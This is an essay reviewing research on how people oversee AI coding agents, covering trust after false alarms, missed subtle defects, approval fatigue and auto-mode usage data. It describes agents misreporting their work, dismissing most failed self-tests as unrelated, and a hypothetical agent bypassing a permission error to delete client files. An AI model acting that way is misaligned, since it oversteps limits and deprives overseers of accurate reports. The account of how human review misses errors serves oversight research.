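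Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether distrust spreads from one kind of error to another. Their 32 undergraduates used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no warnings. For the other three, a synthesised voice warned them when the gauge left its safe range. The warnings were always right for one group, included 32 false alarms over 80 trials for another, and missed 32 of 40 real failures for the last. Participants with faulty warnings knew which kind of error to expect.

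Missed alarms had the predicted effect. While the voice was silent, participants whose aid missed failures steered worse than those with a perfect aid, presumably because they were watching the gauge. When the voice spoke, they responded just as quickly, in about 0.4 seconds. False alarms did more damage, slowing responses to real alarms to 1.7 seconds and also worsening steering during silence. Participants who heard false alarms seem to have kept checking the gauge during silence, although their aid never missed a failure.

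Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms hurt trust in general because they are so noticeable. An operator can recognise a false alarm immediately, but may discover only later, or never, that the system failed to give an alarm. They warn designers not to assume that people notice things in proportion to their consequences. However, the extra alarms may also have distracted participants, or participants may have kept glancing at the gauge to judge the next alarm faster. With about eight people in each group, the experiment could not separate these explanations. Tunstall and colleagues later found that false alarms also lowered dependence on neighbouring aids more than missed alarms did, which fits the idea that conspicuous errors spread distrust further.

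A coding agent raises a false alarm when it warns about a problem that does not exist, and misses a problem when it reports success on faulty work. If these findings carry over to coding agents, a user who keeps getting needless warnings will respond more slowly to the important ones. She may also start to check work that came with no warning, which is where most subtle failures are. But she would not know where to look, and the checking would take attention away from her other work.

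The laboratory results probably overstate how readily people learn from missed alarms, because in Dixon and colleagues' experiment the screen flashed red after every wrong response. Without such feedback, an agent's user doesn't know when it has failed to warn her, so she can't learn from the failure to distrust its silence.

### What people conclude from a language model's answers

A language model can attempt far more kinds of task than a gauge or an alarm, so users see it perform a few and have to guess how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these guesses the human generalization function. In their notation, b(x | f) is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) is the same belief after the person has seen the model's answer to another question,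 x′. The difference between the two measures how much seeing one answer changes what the person expects of the other.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from two standard benchmarks, covering 79 tasks that ranged from arithmetic to law. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise it, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates and sampled more of those. People therefore appear to generalise more readily in this data than they would with random pairs.

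Vafa and colleagues applied their trained model to 10,000 random pairs of questions. It predicted a 46% chance that people would change their belief about one question after seeing a wrong answer to the other, compared with 32% after a right answer. The effect also depended on how related the questions were. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom did not change beliefs about arithmetic. A wrong answer to a basic question about colour was also more likely than a right one to change beliefs about a hard chemistry question, much as Dreyfuss and Raux's account of human projection would predict.

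These habits cause trouble when a model's abilities are uneven in ways people don't expect. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is better by any ordinary test, but a user who sees it do multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third wrong. The weaker model would make no mistakes if its limits were obvious and she used it only for arithmetic.

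To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs would match what eight models could do. When a model answers a question correctly, the score is b, the person's belief that it would. When the model answers wrongly, the score is α(1 − b), so a larger α gives more weight to doubting the model on questions it gets wrong. Each α corresponds to a user who delegates a question only if her belief is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for an α of 1 and 99% for an α of 99. They divided the total by its highest possible value, so the final score is between 0 and 1.

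At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored worst, at 0.466. At 99%, the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

Their data do show the reversal, but it is small. At such a high threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the model, on average, on questions it gets wrong, so the figures mean that people would give either model a bit more than a 60% chance of being right on the questions it fails. People were poor at anticipating failure by any of the eight models, and only slightly worse with GPT-4. The beliefs also came from the trained predictor, not from people who had used these models. All eight models date from around 2023, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's systems.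 The participants also judged single answers, not an agent's work over many steps.

### Why the findings conflict

Small samples may account for some of the disagreement. One of the life-support experiments had 23 usable participants, and the two-gauge experiment had 36. But distrust spread in several gauge experiments and in both surveys, while the results of the two life-support experiments were consistent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

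A better explanation may be that people generalise when they see a common cause. If a rental car's fuel light is broken, the company may have neglected the brakes too. Eight identical aids on one screen seem to come from the same programmer, so a fault in one might affect the others, whereas raising an alarm and diagnosing a fault look like different skills. This explanation also fits the language model results, where a mistake in chemistry made people trust the model less on metabolism. It fits other results less well. Muir and Moray's operators may have seen one faulty component behind both functions, but the life-support aid was a single device too. A single voice in the smart home should also have suggested a common cause, yet it raised trust in the other rooms. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by telling some participants that the parts shared a cause and others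 that they did not.

Time and attention probably matter as well. Lopez and colleagues note that in experiments that found system-wide trust, people often had a hard main task, a second task or a time limit, and were usually novices with less than an hour's exposure to the system. Three of the few experiments to find component-specific trust ran over several days. The life-support students also practised finding faults by hand for four hours before they used the aid. People can tell a system's parts apart when they understand it well, but may fall back on a single impression when they are busy or new to it.

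Experienced users of agents may therefore be worse off than beginners in one respect. Their distrust will be more specific, so they will be less likely to check other kinds of work because of it.

### What a wrongly deleted folder reveals

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear a temporary folder, and it deletes a folder of client invoices. The same agent also calculates her monthly totals. How much she should doubt those totals depends on why it deleted the invoices.

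As an invented example, suppose that before the deletion she thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is careless, meaning that it acts on guesses without checking them. A careless agent would delete the wrong folder in 5% of clean-ups and get 10% of totals wrong, while a careful one would delete the wrong folder in 0.5% of clean-ups and get 2% of totals wrong. She should therefore expect 3.6% of totals to be wrong. After the deletion, she should raise the chance that the agent is careless to 71% and expect 7.7% of totals to be wrong. That is more than twice as many, which is a good reason to recalculate a few by hand. But if the agent simply confused two similar folder names, and such confusion has nothing to do with arithmetic, she should still expect 3.6% of totals to be wrong.

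The deletion is stronger evidence of whether the agent respects limits, though again the cause matters. If the agent mistook the invoices for temporary files, it was still trying to follow its instructions. If it got around a permission error, it disregarded a limit, and the user should worry about everything else it has permission to do, including sending emails and making payments. She can often tell which happened from the log of the agent's commands, which is more reliable than the agent's own explanation.

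The agent's reports deserve the closest look, because its overseer uses them to decide what else to check. If the agent told her at once that it had deleted the wrong folder, that is some evidence that it reports the errors it notices, but little reassurance about errors it doesn't notice, such as a total that leaves out refunds. If it reported only that the temporary files were gone, it either missed a large mistake or left it out, and either way she has reason to doubt its reports on other work, including the totals.

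People who see an agent delete a folder may not conclude, unprompted, that its reports could also be misleading. Participants in Vafa and colleagues' study mostly applied what they learned from one question to others that looked similar, and a deleted folder doesn't look much like a misleading report. A user who generalized the same way would probably restrict the agent's ability to delete files but keep trusting its summaries.

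## Why subtle failures pass review, and whether a conspicuous one helps people catch them

Programmers who distrust an agent will still miss a subtle failure unless they run the right check, such as trying a bill that includes a refund. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They recorded what 36 programmers did between receiving a coding agent's work and handing it on, and varied whether the agent had just failed in an obvious way.

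Each participant used the agent to write six short Python functions, for jobs such as scheduling classes and billing members. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect that the automated checks missed. In the remaining two it contained a blatant defect, such as returning nothing, that made the checks fail, and a comment exposed the problem. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it off, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

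| Task | Silent defect | Example that exposes it | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges classes that run back to back | One class starts the minute another ends | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | Drops members from later classes | A member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | Readings arrive out of order | 4 of 12 |
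| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | The earlier request appears lower down | 5 of 11 |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | The same tag in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, so they missed most of the subtle failures, as the argument under test assumes. But the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. If they had planted six like the billing defect, they would have found that programmers catch most of them. The task may explain part of the difference in how often each defect was caught. The billing task involved reconciling charges, refunds and cancellations, so a bill with a refund is an obvious thing to test. Few people would think unprompted to test two classes that meet at exactly the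 same minute.

### Where the checking goes astray

In 1976, Curry and Gai divided an operator's response to a system failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it, according to a review of failure-detection research by MITRE, a US research organisation. When an agent's work passes every check, the reviewer has nothing to detect, so before any of these steps she must think of what could be wrong and produce the evidence herself. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

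| Step | Tasks that reached it | Defects missed for want of it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required test | 65 of 71 | 6 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, at least one of them by reading the code and editing it directly.

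The hard part for participants was knowing what to test, and laziness explains very little of the misses. Participants relied on the required test alone in only six tasks. More than half of the misses came from people who did check, but in a generic way, for example by rerunning the example they already had or asking the agent to "check" its code without naming anything to look for. Once participants had evidence that revealed the defect, they usually fixed it (26 of 35 cases).

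The researchers sorted participants' messages and test code into categories by hand, and a second coder agreed with the first on 75% of a sample, so the counts at each step are approximate. But the loss at the second step is so much larger than the others that it would still be the largest if some items were miscoded.

One participant reported running the test cases and the required checks, and assuming the code was correct when both passed. Another reported noticing that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, trying an input that did, and seeing the code fail. Both ran tests, so someone looking only at how active they were could easily have missed the difference.

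Some participants handed this part of the work back to the agent, asking it to take care of edge cases or write the tests. An agent might think of a case that the user would not, but if it misunderstood the requirement when it wrote the code, it may misunderstand it again when it writes the test. *FeatureArc*, a benchmark in which agents extend the same software in stages, compares agents' own tests with hidden ones. When a stage ended with the agent's tests passing, the hidden tests for the new feature passed only 52.7% of the time. In comparisons within the same task and stage, the hidden pass rate was 52.9% when the agent's tests passed and 47.9% when they failed, so the agent's test results were a very weak guide to whether the code worked. After a stage that had gone wrong, the hidden tests passed in only 24.5% of cases where the agent's own tests did.

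The agents' handling of failed tests was no better a guide. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed self-test, the agent described the failure as unrelated or pre-existing. Some of those explanations may have been true, but a user who reads "unrelated failure" in a summary has a reason to stop looking at the one place where something visibly went wrong.

### Confidence is a poor warning

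Participants in the programming experiment rarely suspected that they had missed anything. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on the class-times task, which all but one participant got wrong, was 4.08, almost the same as the overall average of 4.13.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. Clicks and keystrokes are therefore probably a poor measure of how well someone oversees an agent.

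Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a little better than their confidence ratings at indicating whether they had fixed a defect, at least relative to each person's usual rating. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, out of 5, on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

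People showed the same overconfidence on a much simpler task. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result and raise an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead of reading all of an AI system's code. Participants saw a function with a description, assumed it was correct, and decided whether an assertion described it properly.

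Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence around 4 out of 5 in both cases. In one task, the function returned the values that two lists have in common, listing each value once. The faulty assertion did not account for duplicates in the first list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned [1], but the assertion gave [1, 1] as the expected result. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The pattern was reversed for a function about matching parentheses.

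At these rates, if one assertion in ten were wrong, review would only reduce the share of wrong assertions from 10% to about 7% of those accepted. The programmers would also reject a quarter of the correct assertions, so about five in six rejections would be mistakes. Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and people might accept even more assertions if errors were rare.

Participants also accepted wrong assertions quickly, taking 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 seconds when they spotted the error. Explanations in plain English did not help overall. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with a complete comment and more confident than with no comment. An agent's summary of its own work could easily have the same flaw, leaving out the important condition even though every sentence is true.

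Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experience improved accuracy, whereas advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more silent defects than beginners did. Those groups were tiny, so the two results may not conflict. Or experience may help people think of what to test more than it helps them judge a single line of logic. The assertions came from two old models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so the experiment is better evidence about programmers than about current systems' errors.

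A follow-up with ten programmers who thought aloud suggests why people miss errors. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, the programmers worked through a counterexample. In 14 of those 18, they were confirming a suspicion they had formed some other way. They mostly looked for a counterexample when they already had doubts, so people may never run the test that would expose an error in plausible work. In principle, a conspicuous failure could raise enough doubt to prompt that test.

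### Looking at the evidence without seeing it

People also miss errors they have the skill to find. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants did a simulated process-control task with a decision aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Participants whose aid disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Accuracy fell much more when the aid gave wrong advice.

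When an automated aid becomes unavailable, the failure is conspicuous and the person knows at once that they have to do the work themselves, whereas wrong advice leaves them thinking it has already been done. Likewise, if an agent crashes halfway through a set of invoices, the person knows there is work left to do, but if it finishes them all and gets the refunds wrong, they think the job is done.

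Reviewers can look at the underlying data and still miss a failure. In the life-support experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 of the 88 students accepted the aid's wrong final diagnosis. Six of them had not looked at all the readings needed to check it, but the other five had looked at them all and still approved the repair.

The researchers stopped the simulation immediately and asked what the students had seen. Of the five who had gone along with the aid's wrong diagnosis, only one could report the contradictory readings correctly, and he could not give a clear reason for following the aid. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. The other could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. Among the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis, only four misremembered or forgot readings in this way.

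*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the same experiment in more detail, along with an earlier one in which 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had first checked it completely.

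Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing, and attribute it to a withdrawal of attention. They doubt that students interpreted the evidence to fit the aid's advice, because the readings were unambiguous and the training was good. They may have dismissed this explanation too quickly, since a normal nitrogen flow is exactly what the three students would have seen if the aid had been right. Their memories seem to reflect, at least partly, what they expected to see. Either way, a record that someone opened a file or a reading is weak evidence that they checked it.

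Similarly, programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases but did not realise what it meant in five of them.

### What checking costs

People know that careful checking is tiring. In interviews before the programming experiment, regular AI users said they checked less when they were short of time or when the AI had been doing well. One participant in the experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort. People might check more closely in real work, where money is at stake, although they would also have deadlines and other jobs to do.

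Two experiments from 2026 tried to measure the burden. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, AI help increased people's mental workload as they tried to understand code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. The paper attributes the increase to programmers having to compare the AI's account of the code with their own, in addition to understanding the code itself. Without AI, people who knew Java well read code more efficiently, but this knowledge did not reduce the effort of dealing with the assistant.

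*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same AI model against using no AI, with 60 participants working on three Python tasks. AI help lowered workload, and people finished faster with more correct code. The other experiment, whose results seem to contradict these, used different tasks. An assistant that writes code removes some of the work, but someone who needs to understand code still has to work through it themselves.

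Fan and colleagues also found that stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next, and that verification load accounted statistically for part of the rise. Their index of verification load combined failed attempts, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switching between activities. Pauses add to the load in this index, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment they were associated with finding the defect. The thinking that catches subtle failures may also tire people, which would make it hard to sustain just because an agent failed conspicuously earlier in the day. Three tasks in a session are too few to show how this develops over a working week.

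Experience does not fully protect reviewers either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, concludes that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and is not overcome by simple practice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned record of the actions of agents that operate a computer on the user's behalf, and its 12 participants found errors faster with it. The test was small, and its speed result does not show that the new record helped people catch errors they would otherwise have missed.

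### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues found that, overall, a failed check made no difference to how closely people examined the agent's next piece of work, though they had expected closer scrutiny. Participants worked through two rounds, each with one correct task, one silent defect and one blatant defect. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the blatant one in the same round, and 40% of those that came after.

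The timing seemed to matter, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after the conspicuous failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a brief increase in scrutiny that a single success can end, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

Even that may be too strong a conclusion, because the 11 tasks came from only six people. If their vigilance had merely worn off, they should have fixed about 39% of the defects, like participants who had not yet seen a failure in that round. They fixed only 9%, which needs some other explanation, such as harder tasks, six unusually unobservant people or bad luck. Seeing the agent complete a task correctly after a conspicuous failure might also make people feel safer than if nothing had gone wrong, but the experiment did not test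 this.

The rise to 50% is no more reliable, because chance would often produce a gap like the one between 12 fixes in 24 tasks and 14 in 36. The published counts also differ by one fix. A rate of 40% after a failure means 14 fixes in 35 tasks, but the counts split by timing add up to 13.

Another problem is that success varied greatly from one defect to another, so the result could depend on which tasks people got. The difference between the two timings remained significant after the researchers compared each result with the average for its task, but they name only two of the six tasks, equipment and waiting list, as appearing in both groups. By the second round, everyone, including the comparison group, had also already seen a blatant defect, because each person met the three conditions in the same order in both rounds.

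The share of silent defects that participants fixed changed more between rounds, rising from 10 of 36 (28%) in the first to 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. In between, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three solutions, so those who had confidently submitted faulty code learned that it had failed.

Participants checked no more often afterwards, doing some extra checking in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second. But the share of tasks with a check aimed at a relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%, and participants became better at understanding what they found. When they had produced evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant.

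A failed check shows that the agent can make mistakes, which most programmers already know. For catching subtle failures, it is more useful to learn that code failed after passing every check, because this shows that the checks are not enough. An agent's user seldom learns of such a failure on the same day.

But the study had no group without feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. By the second round, participants had used the interface for three tasks and had a better idea of what the researchers might plant. One said that failing a task he thought he had done well made him suspect "a trap in the questions". Such suspicion would help in an experiment but might not carry over to ordinary work. Different task difficulty is a less likely explanation, because the researchers varied which set of tasks came first. Participants' average confidence on silent-defect tasks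 barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

### When the extra care lasts

The life-support experiment had a more hopeful result. Only 4.5% of the students who had received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session accepted the wrong one at the end, compared with 20.4% of the others. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses between the two wrong ones.

Reichenbach and colleagues also measured how closely students checked the correct diagnoses during the longer session, which lasted about two hours. Those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink as the session went on. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly, taking about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure. The students kept checking after most of their distrust had gone, so measuring trust alone would have wrongly suggested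 that the failure was losing its effect on their checking.

Whether that checking still prevented mistakes after two hours is much less clear, as the number of students who accepted the final diagnosis shows.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **No early failure** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| **Early failure** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, two students who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with three who had not. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection faded or lasted, and session length had no significant effect on errors overall. The habit of opening the readings did last, but five students in this experiment opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

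That brings the two experiments somewhat closer together, but they still differ in how well people did after a failure. The most likely reason is that the students saw a wrong diagnosis and later had to catch another one, while the programmers saw a function that returned nothing and then had to catch a different kind of error, such as a function that ignored refunds. For the programmers, noticing the first fault gave no clue about the second, even though both came from the same agent. The missed-alarm experiment by Bahner and colleagues fits this explanation, since students who had experienced missed alarms watched for more of them but didn't check diagnoses any more closely.

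The students also knew exactly what to check. They had practiced finding faults by hand for hours, passed a test, and been told to cross-check every diagnosis. In this simulation, two to four readings were enough to settle most diagnoses, so a student who became more suspicious could open the readings he would otherwise have skipped. A suspicious programmer has no comparable list of things to check. She was probably going to run some test anyway, so her suspicion helps only if it makes her think of a different one.

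The consequences of the early failure may also have mattered. After a wrong repair, the student had to control the system by hand until a correct repair was complete. The programmers got a failed check and a comment exposing the problem, which is much milder, and they could even have learned from it that the checks catch the agent's mistakes.

Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. Researchers could learn more fairly easily by showing some programmers a blatant error in how an agent handles refunds and others an unrelated crash, then giving both groups a different function with a silent refund error. If only the first group did better at catching it, that would suggest the kind of error matters.

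Extra checking after a conspicuous failure can help people catch subtle failures that resemble it, if they know where to look, so the premise that such checking never works seems too strong for now. But an agent's users often have neither advantage. The agent does many kinds of work, so its subtle failures may not resemble the conspicuous one, and users may have delegated a task because they could not easily do it themselves.

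How long the effect lasts in ordinary work is unknown. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed recalled an AI tool citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking, but the interviews could not show how long the extra checking lasted. Manzey and colleagues point out that overreliance usually develops over months or years, while researchers have to simulate it in a few hours in the laboratory. Someone who uses an agent every day could easily see hundreds of apparently good results between conspicuous failures, compared with 20 in the longest of these sessions.

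## How people oversee agents in everyday use

People give a coding agent more freedom as they gain experience with it, although they presumably see it fail many times along the way. In Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

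Averages like these would hide a short-lived reaction, such as someone turning off auto-approval for a week after the agent deleted a folder. But the figures suggest that conspicuous failures seldom stop people from handing over more control in the long run, at least among those who keep using the agent.

That last condition excludes anyone who quit after a bad failure before reaching 750 sessions. Trust changed less steadily among the students in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), who may have been less free to quit. Nearly half of them trusted GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, more after a lecture on it. When those students then used it in a project, 49% gained still more trust and 40% lost some.

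### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

| What Claude Code users did | How often |
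|---|---|
| Approved a request to take an action | 97% of requests |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Started a session with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Had a standing rule that allows nearly any command | about 48% of active command-line users |
| Had ever switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |

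Anthropic sells Claude Code, and in both posts it argues for auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. It therefore had a reason to show that people approve prompts carelessly. The difference between 93% and 97% is weak evidence that people are getting more careless, because the two figures may cover different users and periods.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a user is careless. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, 10 of the requests are dangerous, and a careful user and a careless user each approve 97%. The careful user might refuse the 10 dangerous requests and 20 that seem unnecessary, while the careless user might refuse 30 at random and probably let all 10 dangerous ones through.

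Anthropic tested whether people refuse the requests they should, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked far more of these commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

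The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Each of them also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may simply have been the fastest clickers. Even so, 86% is a high approval rate for a command meant to look dangerous. A long run of harmless requests can apparently make even a blatantly destructive one easy to miss at the approval step, which is supposed to be the best moment to stop it.

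### Habit or a better use of attention

One explanation for the rise in auto-approval is that people tire of prompts, start approving them by habit without reading them, and eventually switch them off. The other is that experienced users have learned to use their attention better. If nearly every step is harmless, it may be sensible to let the agent work, step in when something looks wrong, and save careful reading for the result.

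In February, Anthropic leaned toward interpreting the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. In August, it said that people approve prompts largely by reflex. Both could be true, because people could click through prompts without thinking and still watch the agent's work. But both views also support giving the agent more freedom, which is in Anthropic's interest because it sells the agent.

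Interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring than they seem. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing one, whereas a user with auto-approval has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise as more users turn on auto-approval, even if nobody watched more closely. Anthropic also reports auto-approval and interruptions separately, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who auto-approve. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

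Users also have mixed reasons for interrupting agents. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. A stuck agent is conspicuous, so a user who stops one might still miss a subtle failure such as a missing refund. Some of the corrections may have caught subtler errors, but the categories are too broad to tell.

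The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence that people choose what to check closely. A plan is short, arrives less often than a permission prompt and affects everything that follows, so it deserves more attention. However, some rejections will reflect a change in what the user wants more than a mistake in the plan, and a user who reads a plan closely can still miss an error the agent makes when carrying it out.

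More detailed data could separate the two explanations.

| What to measure | If people approve by habit | If people have moved to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each prompt | Equally short for harmless and risky commands | Longer for risky commands |
| Where people use auto-approval | Anywhere, including on live systems | Mostly where mistakes are easy to undo |
| What people do when the agent finishes | Glance at the result and accept it | Read the changes and test specific risks |
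| Errors found later in accepted work | More as auto-approval increases | No more than before |

The last row matters most and is the hardest to fill in, even with Anthropic's data on its own employees. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and it could easily mistake a session that ends with a plausible but wrong total for a success. Claude Code was also improving over those months, so the employees may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

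Approval prompts are becoming rarer. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. Cursor, which makes a rival coding agent, reports that its similar mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. With fewer prompts, users have to do more of their oversight after the work is finished.

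### What developers do with finished work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Reviewing finished work was also the kind of oversight that came up most in these interviews. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They tended to check on it when a run took abnormally long or a conversation dragged on, and one said of the agent's intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does in between." This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users actively monitor agents. But the developers mostly gave their agents small, quick tasks, and people may watch an agent more closely if it runs for an hour.

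The developers used shortcuts when they reviewed the result. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed changes and summaries for anything odd and tended to defer to the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

Each of these shortcuts could let the billing fault through. A plan to "total each customer's charges" sounds fine, the tests pass, and the summary accurately describes code that leaves out refunds. A developer who is new to billing has little reason to object. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, but both agents may leave out refunds if the prompt doesn't mention them.

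Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work. This view has some merit, since the developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One who worked on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. But a shortcut saves the most effort when the work looks fine, as it does when a failure is subtle.

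The interviews also give some idea of what people learn from failures. Developers set up controls in advance against the failures they had met or could imagine. A list of things the agent must never delete, for example, protects only against deletions. After seeing agents make inconsistent technical decisions across a project, one developer learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, and he began writing detailed specifications before the agent produced any code.

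A specification can prevent many kinds of error, including a missing refund if someone thinks to include refunds. But he wanted one that the agent could "blindly follow" so that he would no longer have to examine every step. If he forgot to include refunds, he would then be less likely to catch the omission later.

Fixing one error can also give people a reason to look for others. The developers said that when an agent corrected a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Someone who does a full review after a failed test, instead of only rerunning the test, has a second chance to catch the billing fault.

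*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their exchanges with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model labelled the turns, and some of the corrections probably reflected users' preferences rather than mistakes by the agent.

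People who use agents routinely notice problems. In many laboratory experiments, by contrast, people meet a conspicuous failure after a long run of good results, which may make it more shocking than it would be at work. A developer who corrects an agent every few minutes probably doesn't change her opinion of it much each time. It may take an unusual failure, such as a deleted database, to cause the kind of drop in trust that the experiments found.

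In 41% of sessions, users were vibe coding, meaning that the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they kept. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% by the autumn. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better in these sessions, or users may have looked at it less closely.

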